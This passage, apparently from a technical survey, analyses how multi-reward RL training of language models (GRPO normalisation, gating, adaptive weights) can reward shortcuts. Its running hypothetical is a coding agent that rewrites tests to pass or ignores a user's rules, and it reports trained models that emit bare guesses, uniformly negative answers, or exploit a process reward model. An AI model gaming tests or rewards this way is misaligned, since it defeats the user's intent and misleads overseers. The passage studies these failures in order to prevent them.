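In this example, the coding agent makes four attempts to fix a bug, with a weight of 1 on intent and a smaller weight on the task. The table shows the advantage of an attempt that rewrites the tests, for two such groups of four. In the first group, one other attempt fails honestly and two meet neither term. In the second, none of the other three meets either term.

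| Task weight | Rewrite, one other attempt keeps intent | Rewrite, no attempt keeps intent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.30 | 1.73 |
| 0.1 | −0.42 | 1.73 |
| 0.01 | −0.56 | 1.73 |

In the first group the weight works as intended, and a task weight below one third makes training discourage the rewrite. In the second group the weight has no effect, and training reinforces the rewrite as strongly as it would a full success. If the agent follows the user's instructions in half of its attempts, about 6% of groups of four contain no attempt that follows them. If it follows them in only a fifth of its attempts, that share rises to 41%, or 3% with 16 attempts per group. The weight therefore fails mostly on prompts where the agent usually breaks the instructions.

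The cancellation can also be harmless. When every attempt keeps intent, the task weight drops out again, and task success simply breaks the tie.

In practice, the weight still has a small effect. In *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards*, the advantage in a group whose answers all match is (b − mean b) / (s + ε/λ), where b is the auxiliary score, λ is its coefficient, s is the standard deviation of b, and ε = 0.000001 prevents division by zero. At λ = 0.1, ε/λ is only 0.00001. *Learning Spatiotemporal Sensitivity in Video LLMs via Counterfactual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that a multiplicative bonus also disappears if it scales up every correct rollout in a group by the same factor.

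Two changes to the advantage formula restore the task weight's effect. Removing the division by the standard deviation gives the rewrite in the second group an advantage of 0.75 times the task weight. Normalizing each reward separately, as GDPO does, gives it 1.5 times the task weight before the final rescaling across the batch. These changes have the drawbacks described earlier, including that one model never learned its format.

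### Why an equal sum favors the easier term

*Multi-Reward Hacking*, which Li, Woo and colleagues published in October 2026, examines where training ends up when one term is easier to earn than another. They analyze a single prompt with two yes-or-no terms, a primary one such as correctness and an auxiliary one such as brevity. The model chooses among three behaviors, whose outcomes have these probabilities:

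| Behavior | Both terms | Primary only | Auxiliary only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favors the primary term | c | (1 − c)q | 0 | (1 − c)(1 − q) |
| Favors the auxiliary term | c | 0 | 1 − c | 0 |
| Earns nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The compatibility c is the chance that a response earns both terms. The success rate q is how often behavior that favors the primary term earns it. The auxiliary term is easier to earn because the behavior that favors it always succeeds.

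Theorem 1 covers any symmetric rule, meaning one that gives the same reward when the two scores trade places, as long as it pays more for one success than for none. An equal sum qualifies, but a product doesn't, because it pays nothing for a single success. The theorem states that if c and q are both below 1, GRPO's average updates drive the probability of the auxiliary-favoring behavior to 1 from any starting point. The proof has four steps:

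1. The two useful behaviors earn the same reward when both terms succeed. Otherwise, the auxiliary-favoring behavior always earns credit for one term, while the primary-favoring behavior earns it only with probability q. The average reward of the primary-favoring behavior is therefore lower by (1 − c)(1 − q) times the credit for one term.
2. If the other rewards in a group stay fixed, raising one rollout's reward never lowers its advantage. The auxiliary-favoring behavior thus has the highest average advantage as well.
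3. The behavior that earns nothing has the lowest average advantage, and its probability shrinks toward zero.
4. Advantages average to zero, so once only two behaviors remain, one must have a positive advantage and the other a negative one. The auxiliary-favoring behavior has the positive one and takes over.

With c = 0.1 and q = 0.9, an equal sum gives the auxiliary-favoring behavior an average reward of 1.10 and the primary-favoring behavior 1.01. Li, Woo and colleagues calculated the updates for a model that starts with a 45% chance of the primary-favoring behavior and a 5% chance of the auxiliary-favoring one. The primary-favoring behavior becomes more likely at first, but after about 10,000 updates the model chooses the auxiliary-favoring behavior 99% of the time. If the developer actually values the primary term nine times as much as the auxiliary term, the value of the model's responses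 falls to 0.19, although 0.83 was achievable.

This outcome is a failure only if q × w_P is greater than w_A, where w_P and w_A are the developer's true weights on the primary and auxiliary terms. If the primary term is very unreliable, favoring the auxiliary term may be the better choice.

Unequal weights can prevent the takeover, but how unequal they must be depends on q. The next table gives the largest safe auxiliary weight when the primary weight is 1 and no response can satisfy both reward terms. The two GRPO columns differ in which behavior the model favors at the start.

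| Primary success rate q | GRPO without the standard deviation | GRPO, primary favored at the start | GRPO, auxiliary favored at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.52 | 0.29 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.21 | 0 |

The zero means that the auxiliary term took over at every weight tested, down to 0.001. When the primary term is hard, many groups contain no success on it, and in those groups dividing by the standard deviation cancels the auxiliary weight. Training data mixes easy and hard prompts, so a weight that is safe on one prompt may fail on another. Without that division, any weight below q is safe.

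### Trust-Anchored Gating

Li, Woo and colleagues propose a gate, which they call Trust-Anchored Gating (TAG). One term, the anchor A, controls all the others:

R = A × (1 + λ₁X₁ + λ₂X₂ + …) / (1 + λ₁ + λ₂ + …)

The Xs are the auxiliary terms, and the λs set how much each term adds. With a single auxiliary term and λ = 1, this is the gate with base credit introduced earlier.

Theorem 2 reverses Theorem 1. If the primary term is the anchor, GRPO's average updates drive the model to the primary-favoring behavior from any starting point and for any positive λ, as long as q is above 0 and c is below 1. A response that meets only the auxiliary term earns the lowest possible reward, so its advantage is never positive. A primary success keeps a positive average advantage even when rare.

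Both theorems describe the limit of training, and a real run may stop far short of it. In one calculation with the gate, with q = 0.1 and c = 0.95, training took 1.2 million updates to reach 99%.

To choose the anchor, the method trains a separate copy of the model on each reward term alone for 300 steps. It then measures each copy's drift, meaning how unlikely its responses are under the original model, averaged per token, and picks the term that caused the least. The reasoning is that a model exploiting a shortcut writes things it would almost never have written before. In the main experiments with Qwen3 models, the auxiliary term caused 2.8 to 23 times as much drift as correctness, so the method always chose correctness.

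### What happened in training

The main experiments trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on hard mathematics problems for 500 steps. Correctness was the primary term. The auxiliary term was either brevity, which gave a reward of 1 for any response under 200 tokens, or a deliberately flawed check that gave 1 for any negative final answer. Only about 5% of the correct answers were negative. The table shows pass@4, the share of test problems that a model solved at least once in four attempts.

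| Training reward | Brevity, 1.7B | Brevity, 4B | Negative answers, 1.7B | Negative answers, 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.140 | 0.076 | 0.140 | 0.076 |
| Correctness alone | 0.481 | 0.634 | 0.481 | 0.634 |
| Equal sum | 0.138 | 0.220 | 0.026 | 0.041 |
| Sum with weights of 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.202 | 0.213 | 0.040 | 0.616 |
| Constrained sum | 0.140 | 0.222 | 0.035 | 0.040 |
| Equal sum, terms normalized separately | 0.151 | 0.217 | 0.033 | 0.021 |
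| TAG | 0.453 | 0.581 | 0.494 | 0.632 |

When brevity was the second term, models trained on the summed rewards learned to answer without working through the problem. Asked for the remainder when 46 to the power of 925 is divided by 21, the smaller model trained on an equal sum wrote only a boxed 1, which is wrong. The version trained on the gated reward worked through the problem and found the correct answer, 4. On the 4B model, the gate cut the average response from 310 tokens to 175 and lowered pass@4 by about five percentage points, while the equal sum cut the average response to 9 tokens.

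Short wrong answers became more common in the smaller model even though the gate gave no reward for them. After gated training, 39% of its responses were both short and wrong, whereas only 2% had been short at all before training. A model can learn to produce an unrewarded outcome as a side effect of learning a related behavior.

Lowering the auxiliary weight delayed the collapse but did not prevent it. Li, Woo and colleagues tried several weights from 0.1 to 0.5 on the 1.7B model with the negative-answer reward. In every run, the model ended up giving negative answers almost all the time, and the share of correct responses fell to 2% or 3%, compared with 31% with the gate.

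The exception was the 4B model, which kept a pass@4 of 0.616 with weights of 0.9 and 0.1 and gave negative answers only 4% of the time. When trained on correctness alone, it answers about half of the problems correctly in a single attempt, compared with 31% for the smaller model, so it should produce fewer groups without a correct answer, where the weight cancels. Based on the safe-weight thresholds, this may explain the exception. But the same weights failed on this model when brevity was the other reward, so a developer couldn't have relied on them without testing.

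The constrained sum adjusted the auxiliary weight until the auxiliary term succeeded at least half the time. With the negative-answer reward, this required negative answers on 50% of problems when only 5% called for them. Once the auxiliary rate passed 50%, the weight fell to zero within about 20 steps, yet the model didn't recover even when training on correctness alone. This shows that a collapse is hard to undo, but it doesn't test the kind of constraint a developer would use to limit violations of the more important term.

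Li, Woo and colleagues used only equal weights when they tested training without standard-deviation normalization and training with separately normalized terms. They therefore did not test a promising version of the sum, which has unequal weights and no standard-deviation normalization. Their thresholds imply that this version should keep the intended ranking whenever the auxiliary weight is below the primary term's success rate.

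The pattern held in most other settings. When the auxiliary term rewarded fast programs, the equal sum lowered the 4B model's pass@4 on programming problems from 0.459 to 0.350, while the gate raised it to 0.595. With the negative-answer reward, two Llama models ended near 0.08 under the equal sum and near 0.94 under the gate. Under an equal sum, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model performed about as well as with correctness-only training for most of the run, then collapsed from about 70% correct responses to 4%, so a short trial would have missed the problem. The sum did much less damage when the auxiliary term rewarded brevity. The same model then ended at 58% under the sum, 66% under the gate and 71% under correctness alone.

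### When user intent is the harder term

Theorem 1 doesn't depend on what the reward terms measure. If satisfying user intent is harder than completing the task, weighting the two rewards equally tends to train the model to complete the task and ignore the user's instructions.

Suppose a user asks an agent to reorganize a customer database while following a dozen rules. If the agent tries to follow the rules, it manages to do so in 80% of runs but never finishes the task in time. If it ignores them, it always finishes. With equal weights, the average reward is 0.8 for trying to follow the rules and 1 for ignoring them, so training favors ignoring them. If the only rule is instead not to delete anything, an agent that does nothing always follows it, while one that deletes records finishes the task in 80% of runs. Doing nothing now earns 1 and deleting records earns 0.8, so training favors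 doing nothing. The weights are the same in both cases, but each time training favors the term that is easier to satisfy.

The agent that rewrites tests fits this pattern less neatly. Leaving the test files alone is easy, so an honest attempt always earns the intent term and sometimes the task term, while rewriting the tests earns only the task term. With an equal sum, honest attempts therefore earn more on average whenever the agent has some chance of a real repair. Theorem 1 assumes that both behaviors meet both terms equally often, so it doesn't apply here. It is most relevant to instructions that are hard to follow or that make the task much harder to finish.

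TAG's way of choosing an anchor is also a poor fit for intent. Low drift shows that a reward term is close to what the model already does, not that the user cares about it most. If an instruction to answer in Cantonese changed a model more than the task did, as it could, TAG would make the task the anchor. A developer who wants intent to come first would do better to choose it as the anchor directly. The drift method also assumes that at least one term has no unusual shortcut, but an intent term may have one if an agent can satisfy it by doing nothing.

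The auxiliary rewards in these experiments were also artificial. Li, Woo and colleagues designed them to be easy to exploit, and none measured whether a response followed a user's instructions. The experiments show that an easy reward term can displace a hard one, but not how often this happens with realistic reward terms for user intent.

### Changing a weight or adding a condition

Liu and colleagues tested weights with a more ordinary second term, response length. They trained a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 on the correctness and 4,000-token length rewards described earlier, with GRPO and with GDPO. They kept the correctness weight at 1 and tried length weights of 1, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25.

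Reducing the length weight to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong AIME responses by at most 1.3 percentage points and sometimes lowered it, even though a lower weight should let the model write longer responses when it needs them. The share clearly rose only at 0.25. Cancellation within groups can't fully explain the weak effect of the smaller reductions, because GDPO preserves the weights. Liu and colleagues attribute it to the difference in difficulty between the length and correctness rewards. In training runs with equal weights, models reached nearly the full length reward within about 100 steps, while correctness dropped.

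They then gave the length reward only for correct answers, which makes correctness the gate. The table shows the results on AIME with a length weight of 1.

| Training | Accuracy | Responses over 4,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO, separate length reward | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GRPO, length conditional on correctness | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO, separate length reward | 53.1% | 0.2% |
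| GDPO, length conditional on correctness | 57.7% | 12.3% |

Under GDPO, the condition raised accuracy by 4.6 points, to above the untrained model's, but also increased length violations by 12.1 points. Accuracy gains on the other benchmarks were smaller, at 1.9 points on one set of competition problems and none on MATH. With the condition in place, lowering the length weight from 1 to 0.25 steadily increased the share of overlong responses, so the weight began to work as a developer would expect.

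The experiment supports gating as a way to enforce a ranking, but its gate put the task first. If the length limit had been an explicit instruction from the user, the better-performing model would have broken it 60 times as often. The experiment did not test the reverse condition, which would reward a correct answer only if it stayed within the limit.

### Normalization can undo a gate as well

Even when a gate determines which rewards a response can earn, normalizing each reward separately can change how much those rewards count. *CONCUR* gives an example with eight correct responses, in which a length reward has the same weight as correctness and only correct responses can earn it. If one response scores 0.01 lower on length than the others, GDPO's first two steps give it an advantage of −2.47. In a group with four correct and four wrong responses, where all the correct ones have full scores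 for length, each wrong response gets −1.87. In these examples, GDPO penalizes a correct response for a trivial difference in length more than it penalizes a wrong response for being wrong.

The order of two responses can also change if the gate opens at a threshold. Suppose the task reward is gated on the intent score, with a threshold of 0.5. A response that scores 0.9 for intent but fails the task passes the gate, and so does one that scores 0.7 and completes the task. GDPO's advantages for the two terms then cancel, as they did without a gate, so the gate does not rank the response with the higher intent score first.

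*CONCUR* corrects this by replacing the gated term's normalized scores with the closest scores that never contradict the main term. Here it averages the two task scores to zero, so the response with the higher intent score gets 0.71 and the other gets −0.71. By default, it also gives equal gated scores to all responses with a perfect main score. That prevents tiny length differences from mattering, but it would be a mistake with intent as the main term, because the developer would want task success to separate responses that all fully follow the user's instructions. Applying only the ordering rule would keep that signal.

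On a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the default method averaged 48.8 in mathematics, compared with 41.3 for GDPO, and 58.7 over 15 benchmarks, compared with 54.3. Halving the weights of the gated terms improved mathematics far less than removing the terms, because even with smaller weights they still determine which answers are favored when every answer in a group is correct. Like strict priority, the ordering rule is sensitive to small differences in the main score.

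### Weights that adapt during training

In *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026) give the most direct reply to critics of additive rewards by accepting that fixed weights fail but still summing the rewards. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with equal weights on accuracy, format and length. Between steps 35 and 40, the total reward rose from 1.45 to 1.97 while the accuracy reward fell from 0.26 to 0.09, because the model had learned to write short, well-formatted answers that were wrong.

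Their method, Adaptive Multi-Reward Projection (AMRP), recalculates the weights during training from running statistics. It computes three factors for each term:

- **Shortfall** grows as the term's average score falls below the average of all the terms.
- **Volatility** grows with the term's standard deviation relative to its mean.
- **Progress** grows when the term has stopped improving or is getting worse.

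AMRP multiplies the three factors for each term and scales the results so that the weights average 1. For example, suppose accuracy averages 0.2 and format and length each average 0.95, with yes-or-no scores and no recent change. The default settings then give accuracy a weight of about 2.78 and format and length weights of about 0.11 each.

The table gives average scores on three mathematics benchmarks.

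| Weights | Accuracy | Format | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 55.92 | 25.58 | 56.42 |
| Equal | 37.53 | 94.36 | 94.18 |
| Fixed, accuracy counts double | 45.92 | 97.17 | 97.06 |
| AMRP | 60.72 | 70.19 | 69.34 |

Training with equal weights made the model much less accurate, and doubling the relative weight on accuracy recovered less than half of the loss. AMRP raised accuracy above the starting level, but format compliance fell by about 24 points. Yuan, Fan and colleagues explain that the model reasons for longer on harder problems and often reaches the 3,000-token limit before it closes the required tags.

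Improving accuracy did not always require a large loss of format. On a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, AMRP raised accuracy from 15.87 to 18.60, while the format score fell by less than a point. The training algorithm also mattered. AMRP raised accuracy over equal weights from 52.54 to 57.24 with GDPO, and from 54.34 to 57.79 with the older PPO method. Much of the damage under the equal sum therefore came from combining it with GRPO.

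AMRP shows that a sum can protect a hard term if its weights adapt during training. However, it gives more weight to whichever term is lagging, which may not be the most important one. Suppose an agent keeps to the user's intent in 95% of runs but completes only 20% of tasks. With the same settings and no recent change, AMRP would weight the task at about 1.94 and intent at 0.06. Rewriting the tests would then earn over 30 times as much as failing honestly, so the reward would fail the priority test badly.

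A developer can counter this with a prior, a fixed multiplier on each adaptive weight. In this example, the prior on intent would have to be about 35 times the prior on the task just to make the two outcomes equal. Even then, the weights would cancel under GRPO in any group with only two levels of reward.

### When a sum improves a given term

Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, offer a more general account of when a sum helps or harms one of its terms. For a small update that raises the combined score s, they prove that the change in any term r is approximately

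step size × average over prompts of Cov(r, s)

The covariance is positive if responses with a higher combined score also tend to score higher on r. In that case the update improves r, and if the covariance is negative the update makes r worse. For a weighted sum of intent and task scores, the covariance for intent is

w_I × Var(I) + w_T × Cov(I, T)

The first term, w_I Var(I), is never negative. The second, w_T Cov(I, T), is negative if responses that complete the task are more likely to break instructions. Intent therefore improves only if w_I/w_T is greater than −Cov(I, T)/Var(I).

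Lu and Jiang consider a model that chooses between two modes of response. If p is the probability of one mode, the covariance is p(1 − p) times the difference in r between the modes times the difference in s. In the database example, the careful behavior is 0.8 higher on intent and 1 lower on the task, so its combined score is higher by 0.8w_I − w_T. Intent improves only if its weight is more than 1.25 times the task weight. This agrees with the threshold that Li, Woo and colleagues found for GRPO without the standard deviation, where the auxiliary weight must be less than the success rate of the primary term, here 0.8.

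The law also explains why a term can improve early in training and decline later under the same weights. The responses the model samples change during training, so the covariance can change sign.

To see how common such declines are, Lu and Jiang trained three small models on mathematics with rewards for accuracy, conciseness and clarity. They compared ten ways of combining the rewards, including their own. In 19 of 30 runs, accuracy fell well below its peak while another reward improved. Eighteen of those runs used one of the two Qwen2.5 models, and the other used the ordinary weighted sum on the newer Qwen3 model. Group normalization is not the only cause, because the main experiments didn't use GRPO. With GRPO, the count was similar, at 21 of 30. A Qwen2.5 model trained on accuracy alone ended at 53.5% accuracy, compared with 35.9% when trained on the sum of all three rewards, which indicates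 that combining the rewards caused most of the decline.

The covariance only partly predicted the results. In an instruction-following experiment, it was negative for helpfulness on 42% of prompts, and helpfulness fell slightly while adherence to the stated constraints rose. On mathematics, however, accuracy fell from its peak even though its covariance was almost never negative. In a summarization experiment, coverage of the source text fell from 0.241 to 0.054, although its covariance was negative on only 2% of prompts. Lu and Jiang note that the law describes one small step and can't predict where a long run will end.

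A controller called COVER raises a reward term's weight whenever the term's running covariance drops below a chosen target. On mathematics with a Qwen2.5 model, the highest target raised final accuracy from 35.8% to 43.5%, with the accuracy weight reaching 74% of the total, but conciseness fell from 0.96 to 0.86. COVER worked best when a term declined gradually, and it couldn't prevent or reverse the collapse in summarization.

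Unlike AMRP, COVER lets the developer choose which term to protect, so the developer could set a target for intent alone. They would need to choose that target carefully, because covariance also shrinks when a term stops varying. If nearly every rollout already follows the user's instructions, the controller would keep raising the intent weight even though nothing is wrong.

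## Does a gate leave the model enough to learn from?

The most serious objection to gates is that they can withhold reward so often that the model stops learning. Under GRPO, the model learns nothing from a group in which every rollout earns zero, and each condition added to the reward makes such groups more common. They are most common on hard prompts, where the model has the most to learn.

### How often a group earns nothing

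Suppose the coding agent completes the task in 10% of its rollouts and keeps to the user's intent in 30%, independently of each other. With eight rollouts per group, the chance that at least one of them earns a reward is:

- **Reward for the task alone:** 1 − 0.9⁸, or about 57%.
- **Product of the two terms:** 1 − 0.97⁸, or about 22%, because only 3% of rollouts pass both tests.

The developer would need 28 rollouts per group to get back to 57%. If it discarded the empty groups instead, as Mistral did, it would have to sample 37 rollouts on average for each useful group of eight.

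Assuming independence is optimistic if the instructions make the task harder. If only 1% of rollouts passed both tests, 8% of groups would contain a reward. But if every successful rollout also followed the user's intent, the share of groups with a reward would stay at 57%.

A check that misses good responses makes the problem worse. Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid Reinforcement*, tested several checkers on 750 responses to math problems whose answers are hard to verify. The most accurate rule-based checker recognized 68.4% of the correct answers, and the most conservative only 10.1%. If the task check in the example recognized 68.4% of real successes, the share of groups with a reward would fall from 22% to 15%.

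Empty groups, in which no rollout for a prompt earns any reward, are already common with a single reward. *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) reports the share of prompts with empty groups when Qwen2.5 models were trained on correctness. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the share fell from 45.6% to 39.9% on one set of competition problems after one pass through the data, and from 82.9% to 78.2% on a harder set. A 7-billion-parameter model did little better. The commonly used penalty for drifting from the starting model still applies to empty groups, so the model can get worse at hard prompts rather than stay the same.

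Base credit creates a difference in reward within most of these groups. Under the intent gate, I(1 + T)/2, about 94% of groups in the example contain such a difference, but still only 22% contain a full success. Groups with a difference but no full success teach the agent to keep to its instructions, but not how to finish the task.

### A rule that pays only for joint success

Li, Woo and colleagues tested what happens without base credit. Their AND rule sets the reward to the lower of the two scores, which equals their product when each score is 0 or 1. They used it in the experiments described earlier, where the second term rewarded either responses under 200 tokens or negative final answers.

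| Second term | Model | pass@4, correctness alone | pass@4, AND rule | Correct in one attempt, AND rule | Second term met, AND rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brevity | 1.7B | 0.481 | 0.142 | 12.5% | 100% |
| Brevity | 4B | 0.634 | 0.219 | 20.5% | 100% |
| Negative answers | 1.7B | 0.481 | 0.387 | 21.5% | 3.9% |
| Negative answers | 4B | 0.634 | 0.051 | 3.7% | 76.1% |

With brevity, the smaller model ended at 0.140, almost where it had started. Both models wrote nine tokens on average, which is enough for a boxed number but no reasoning.

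A rule that never rewards brevity alone can still produce this result. Before training, only 0.6% of the smaller model's responses were both short and correct. If that rate were the same on every problem, about 5% of groups of eight would contain a rewarded response, compared with 43% if correctness alone were rewarded. Every rewarded response was short, so training made short responses more likely. Bare guesses were correct often enough to keep receiving some reward, while a correct 300-token solution received none.

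Models trained with Trust-Anchored Gating would have scored higher under the AND rule than the models that were trained on it and learned to guess. Their responses were both short and correct 16.4% of the time at the smaller size and 33.2% at the larger. This is probably because a model first has to find correct long solutions and then shorten them. Trust-Anchored Gating gives half the maximum reward for a correct long solution, while the AND rule gives none.

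With negative answers, the collapse has a slightly different cause. Only about 5% of the problems have a negative correct answer, so on the other 95% no response can earn a reward. The smaller model still learned something from the few problems where a reward was possible. The larger one learned to give negative answers on three quarters of all problems. Doing so could earn a reward on the 5%, and it didn't lower the reward on the rest because correct answers there also earned zero.

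The models' starting ability also matters. Two Llama models that already solved about half of their problems kept an accuracy of 55% to 62% under the AND rule with brevity, compared with 77% when rewarded for correctness alone, because they learned to reason within a 128-token limit. Under the AND rule with negative answers, these models collapsed too, to a pass@4 of 0.083 and 0.235.

### Base credit for meeting the user's conditions

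In *R3S*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models to reason in the language of the question (French, Portuguese, Japanese, Korean or Thai). Models often switch to English because they reason better in it. A response gets a reward of 1 if it is correct and passes checks on format, language and repetition, 0.1 if it is wrong but passes the checks, and 0 otherwise.

If C is 1 when a response passes all the checks and T is 1 when its answer is correct, the reward is:

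R = C × (0.1 + 0.9T)

This is an intent gate with the same base credit as Mistral's format gate, though its checks are a narrow proxy for intent. It passes the priority test because a wrong answer in the right language earns 0.1, while a correct answer in English earns 0.

The size of the base credit affects how training treats an honest failure when the same group contains a full success. The table gives the advantages in a group of six responses, the group size Liu, Wang and colleagues used.

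| Response | No base credit | Base credit 0.1 | Base credit 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, right language (one) | 2.04 | 2.03 | 1.79 |
| Wrong, right language (one) | −0.41 | −0.21 | 0.60 |
| Correct, in English (four) | −0.41 | −0.46 | −0.60 |

A base credit of 0.1 ranks the honest failure above the violation but still discourages it. A credit of 0.5 reinforces it.

The researchers compared R3S with training on correctness alone and with a sum that added 0.1 for using the right language. The next table shows the average share of mathematics problems that each model solved while reasoning in the language of the question.

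| Model | Correctness alone | Correctness plus 0.1 for language | R3S |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 1.5B | 0.4% | 24.1% | 36.1% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0% | 36.7% | 47.4% |
| Qwen3 4B | 0% | 55.5% | 63.7% |

When trained on correctness alone, the 4B model solved 63.0% of the problems but never reasoned in the right language. With R3S, it solved 63.7% and always reasoned in the right language, so putting the instruction first didn't have to reduce accuracy.

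The sum fails the priority test because it gives 1 to a correct answer in the wrong language and 0.1 to a wrong answer in the right one. With the DeepSeek model, it also failed in practice, but only in Korean. Trained with the sum, the model solved 38.9% of the Korean problems but none of them in Korean, while with R3S it solved 26.2% in Korean. We can't attribute the whole difference to the gate, because R3S also trains the model to translate questions and gives it hints. The researchers also didn't vary the base credit.

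The hints are a second way to fix empty groups. If all six responses to a problem are wrong, the model receives roughly the first 200 tokens of one of its own correct English solutions and tries six more times. This produced at least one correct answer in 70% to 80% of cases. Adding hints to a simpler version of the method raised the 1.7B model's score from 44.1% to 46.5%, although the test included no hints. Hints change the prompt but not the reward, so they don't affect priority.

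### When doing nothing pays

Base credit carries the opposite risk. An agent can satisfy some instructions by doing nothing, as in the database example, and base credit then rewards that inaction.

Let b be the base credit, q the chance that a real attempt stays within the user's instructions, and s the chance that such an attempt succeeds. Doing nothing earns b. An attempt earns q × (b + (1 − b)s) on average, so it pays better only if:

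s > b(1 − q) / (q(1 − b))

If attempts stay within the instructions 80% of the time, the agent needs a success rate above 25% for trying to earn more than doing nothing when the base credit is 0.5, but only above 2.8% when it is 0.1. In the opening example, where the agent stays within the instructions 30% of the time and succeeds 10% of the time when it does, an attempt earns 0.165 on average and doing nothing earns 0.5. With a base credit of 0.1, an attempt earns 0.057 and doing nothing still earns more, at 0.1. The credit would have to be below about 0.04 for an attempt to earn more.

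If attempts never break an instruction, q is 1 and trying always earns at least as much reward as not trying. The danger arises when an honest attempt might break an instruction, or when a judge sometimes reports a violation that didn't happen.

A small base credit is also less protective under GRPO than these averages suggest. If one rollout does nothing and the others all break an instruction, the size of the credit cancels, just as a weight does, so a credit of 0.01 reinforces the idle rollout as strongly as a credit of 0.5. The size matters only in groups that also contain a full success.

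*What Training Data Teaches RL Memory Agents* (2026) describes a run in which agents that answer questions using a stored memory earned reward only for following the required format. The reward added up to 0.2 for format to a score for matching the correct answer exactly. With four rollouts per group, the answer score was zero at every step for several hundred steps, so the total never exceeded 0.2. After the researchers replaced exact matching with a measure of word overlap, the average answer score was 0.23 by step 5.

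That reward was a sum, but a graded task score would help an intent gate in the same way. Under I(1 + T)/2, an idle agent earns 0.5, and one that passes half of the tests while following its instructions earns 0.75. A developer can also score idleness as a failure of intent, since the user asked for the work. R3S limits the risk by discarding any group that still contains no correct answer after the hint, so the model never trains on compliance when every answer in the group is wrong.

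### Grading responses on each side of the gate

Tao and colleagues fill empty groups with a second source of scores. Their method, HERO, uses a rule-based check to sort responses into correct and incorrect, and a reward model to grade the responses on each side. Let z be a response's reward-model score, rescaled so that the lowest on its side is 0 and the highest is 1. The reward is:

- **Incorrect responses:** −α + 2αz
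- **Correct responses:** 1 − β + 2βz

With α and β both at 0.05, incorrect responses earn between −0.05 and 0.05 and correct ones between 0.95 and 1.05. A response that fails the check therefore always earns less than one that passes, whatever the reward model's scores. Those scores still distinguish between failed responses: if all four responses in a group fail and the reward model scores them 1, 2, 3 and 5, standard GRPO gives them advantages of −1.02, −0.44, 0.15 and 1.32.

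The table shows average scores for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained on 2,000 problems with easily checked answers.

| Training reward | Four tests with easily checked answers | Two tests with hard-to-check answers |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 56.4 | 54.6 |
| Rule-based check alone | 58.3 | 57.1 |
| HERO | 62.0 | 66.3 |

When the answers to the training problems were hard to check, training with the check alone gave a score of 47.4 on the first four tests, slightly below the model's score before reinforcement learning, while training with HERO gave 56.8.

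Most of the benefit came from grading the incorrect responses. On one test with hard-to-check answers, the model scored 62.2 with no grading, 65.2 when only correct responses were graded, 68.4 when only incorrect responses were graded, and 73.2 when both were. Widening the range of grades lowered scores when the training answers were easy to check, but a moderate increase helped when the training data mixed easy-to-check and hard-to-check answers.

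HERO ranks correctness first. A developer could put intent first by using the intent check as the gate and grading task progress separately among the attempts that pass and those that fail. But if all four attempts rewrote the tests and failed the check, the one that got furthest would receive the 1.32, and training would reinforce a violation. Grading failed attempts by how serious the violation was would avoid this. Giving them all zero would too, but it would remove the grading of failed attempts, which was the half of the method that helped most.

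### Step-level feedback for empty groups

VeriGate leaves the ordinary reward unchanged unless every rollout in a group earns zero. In that case, it uses a process reward model, a network that scores each step of a solution. The method adds each step's score to the scores of all later steps, so three steps with scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 get totals of 1.8, 0.9 and 0.1. It then compares each total with the group average and applies the result to every token in that step, so a wrong solution can earn credit for a good beginning.

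Agrawal and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with and without this restriction. The averages below cover six mathematics benchmarks.

| Training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| GRPO on correctness | 24.8% |
| Step-level feedback in every group | 21.7% |
| VeriGate | 27.8% |
| Product of the step scores in every group | 10.0% |
| Product of the step scores in empty groups only | 26.7% |

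Both kinds of step feedback did harm when they replaced the correctness check entirely and helped when they only filled in for it. The researchers average the relative improvements to report a gain of about 20% for VeriGate. The gain is 3.0 percentage points, and more than two thirds of that came from a single benchmark. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the average rose from 42.0% to 43.6%.

The model trained on the product of step scores in every group had learned to exploit the process reward model used in training. Its solutions averaged 0.51 with that reward model but only 0.03 with an independent one. VeriGate's solutions averaged 0.20 and 0.14, respectively.

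VeriGate preserves the order of rewards in any group where the main reward distinguishes between rollouts. If the main reward were the product of intent and task, though, the fallback would supply the training signal in 78% of the groups in the opening example. A fallback that scored only progress on the task could reinforce an agent for rewriting the tests, so the fallback has to put intent first as well.

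### Soft and staged gates

Softening the gate can undo its purpose. Li, Woo and colleagues tried a "soft-AND", which passes each score through a smooth function and adds the results. With yes-or-no scores, this is an equal sum on a different scale, and GRPO removes the scale. Accuracy in a single attempt fell to between 2.6% and 3.7% with negative answers, as it did under the ordinary sum. The soft-AND gave the empty groups a signal to learn from, but it did so by again letting a high score on one criterion make up for a low score on another.

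A hard gate can work if other rewards support it. In *Beyond Inference-Time Search*, Massoudi, Apaza and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter coding model to write programs that choose the most valuable set of items under strict constraints, such as prerequisites and forbidden pairs. The reward for the selection's value is up to 0.7, but it drops to zero if the program violates any constraint. The gate does not affect the remaining 0.3, which is for format and code quality.

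The trained model's programs met all the constraints on 97.8% of test problems, compared with 85.6% for the best of 64 attempts by the original model. A soft version of the gate failed. The researchers also sampled 64 rollouts per prompt, which in the opening example would raise the share of groups with at least one full success from 22% to 86%. One of the supporting rewards faded as training progressed.

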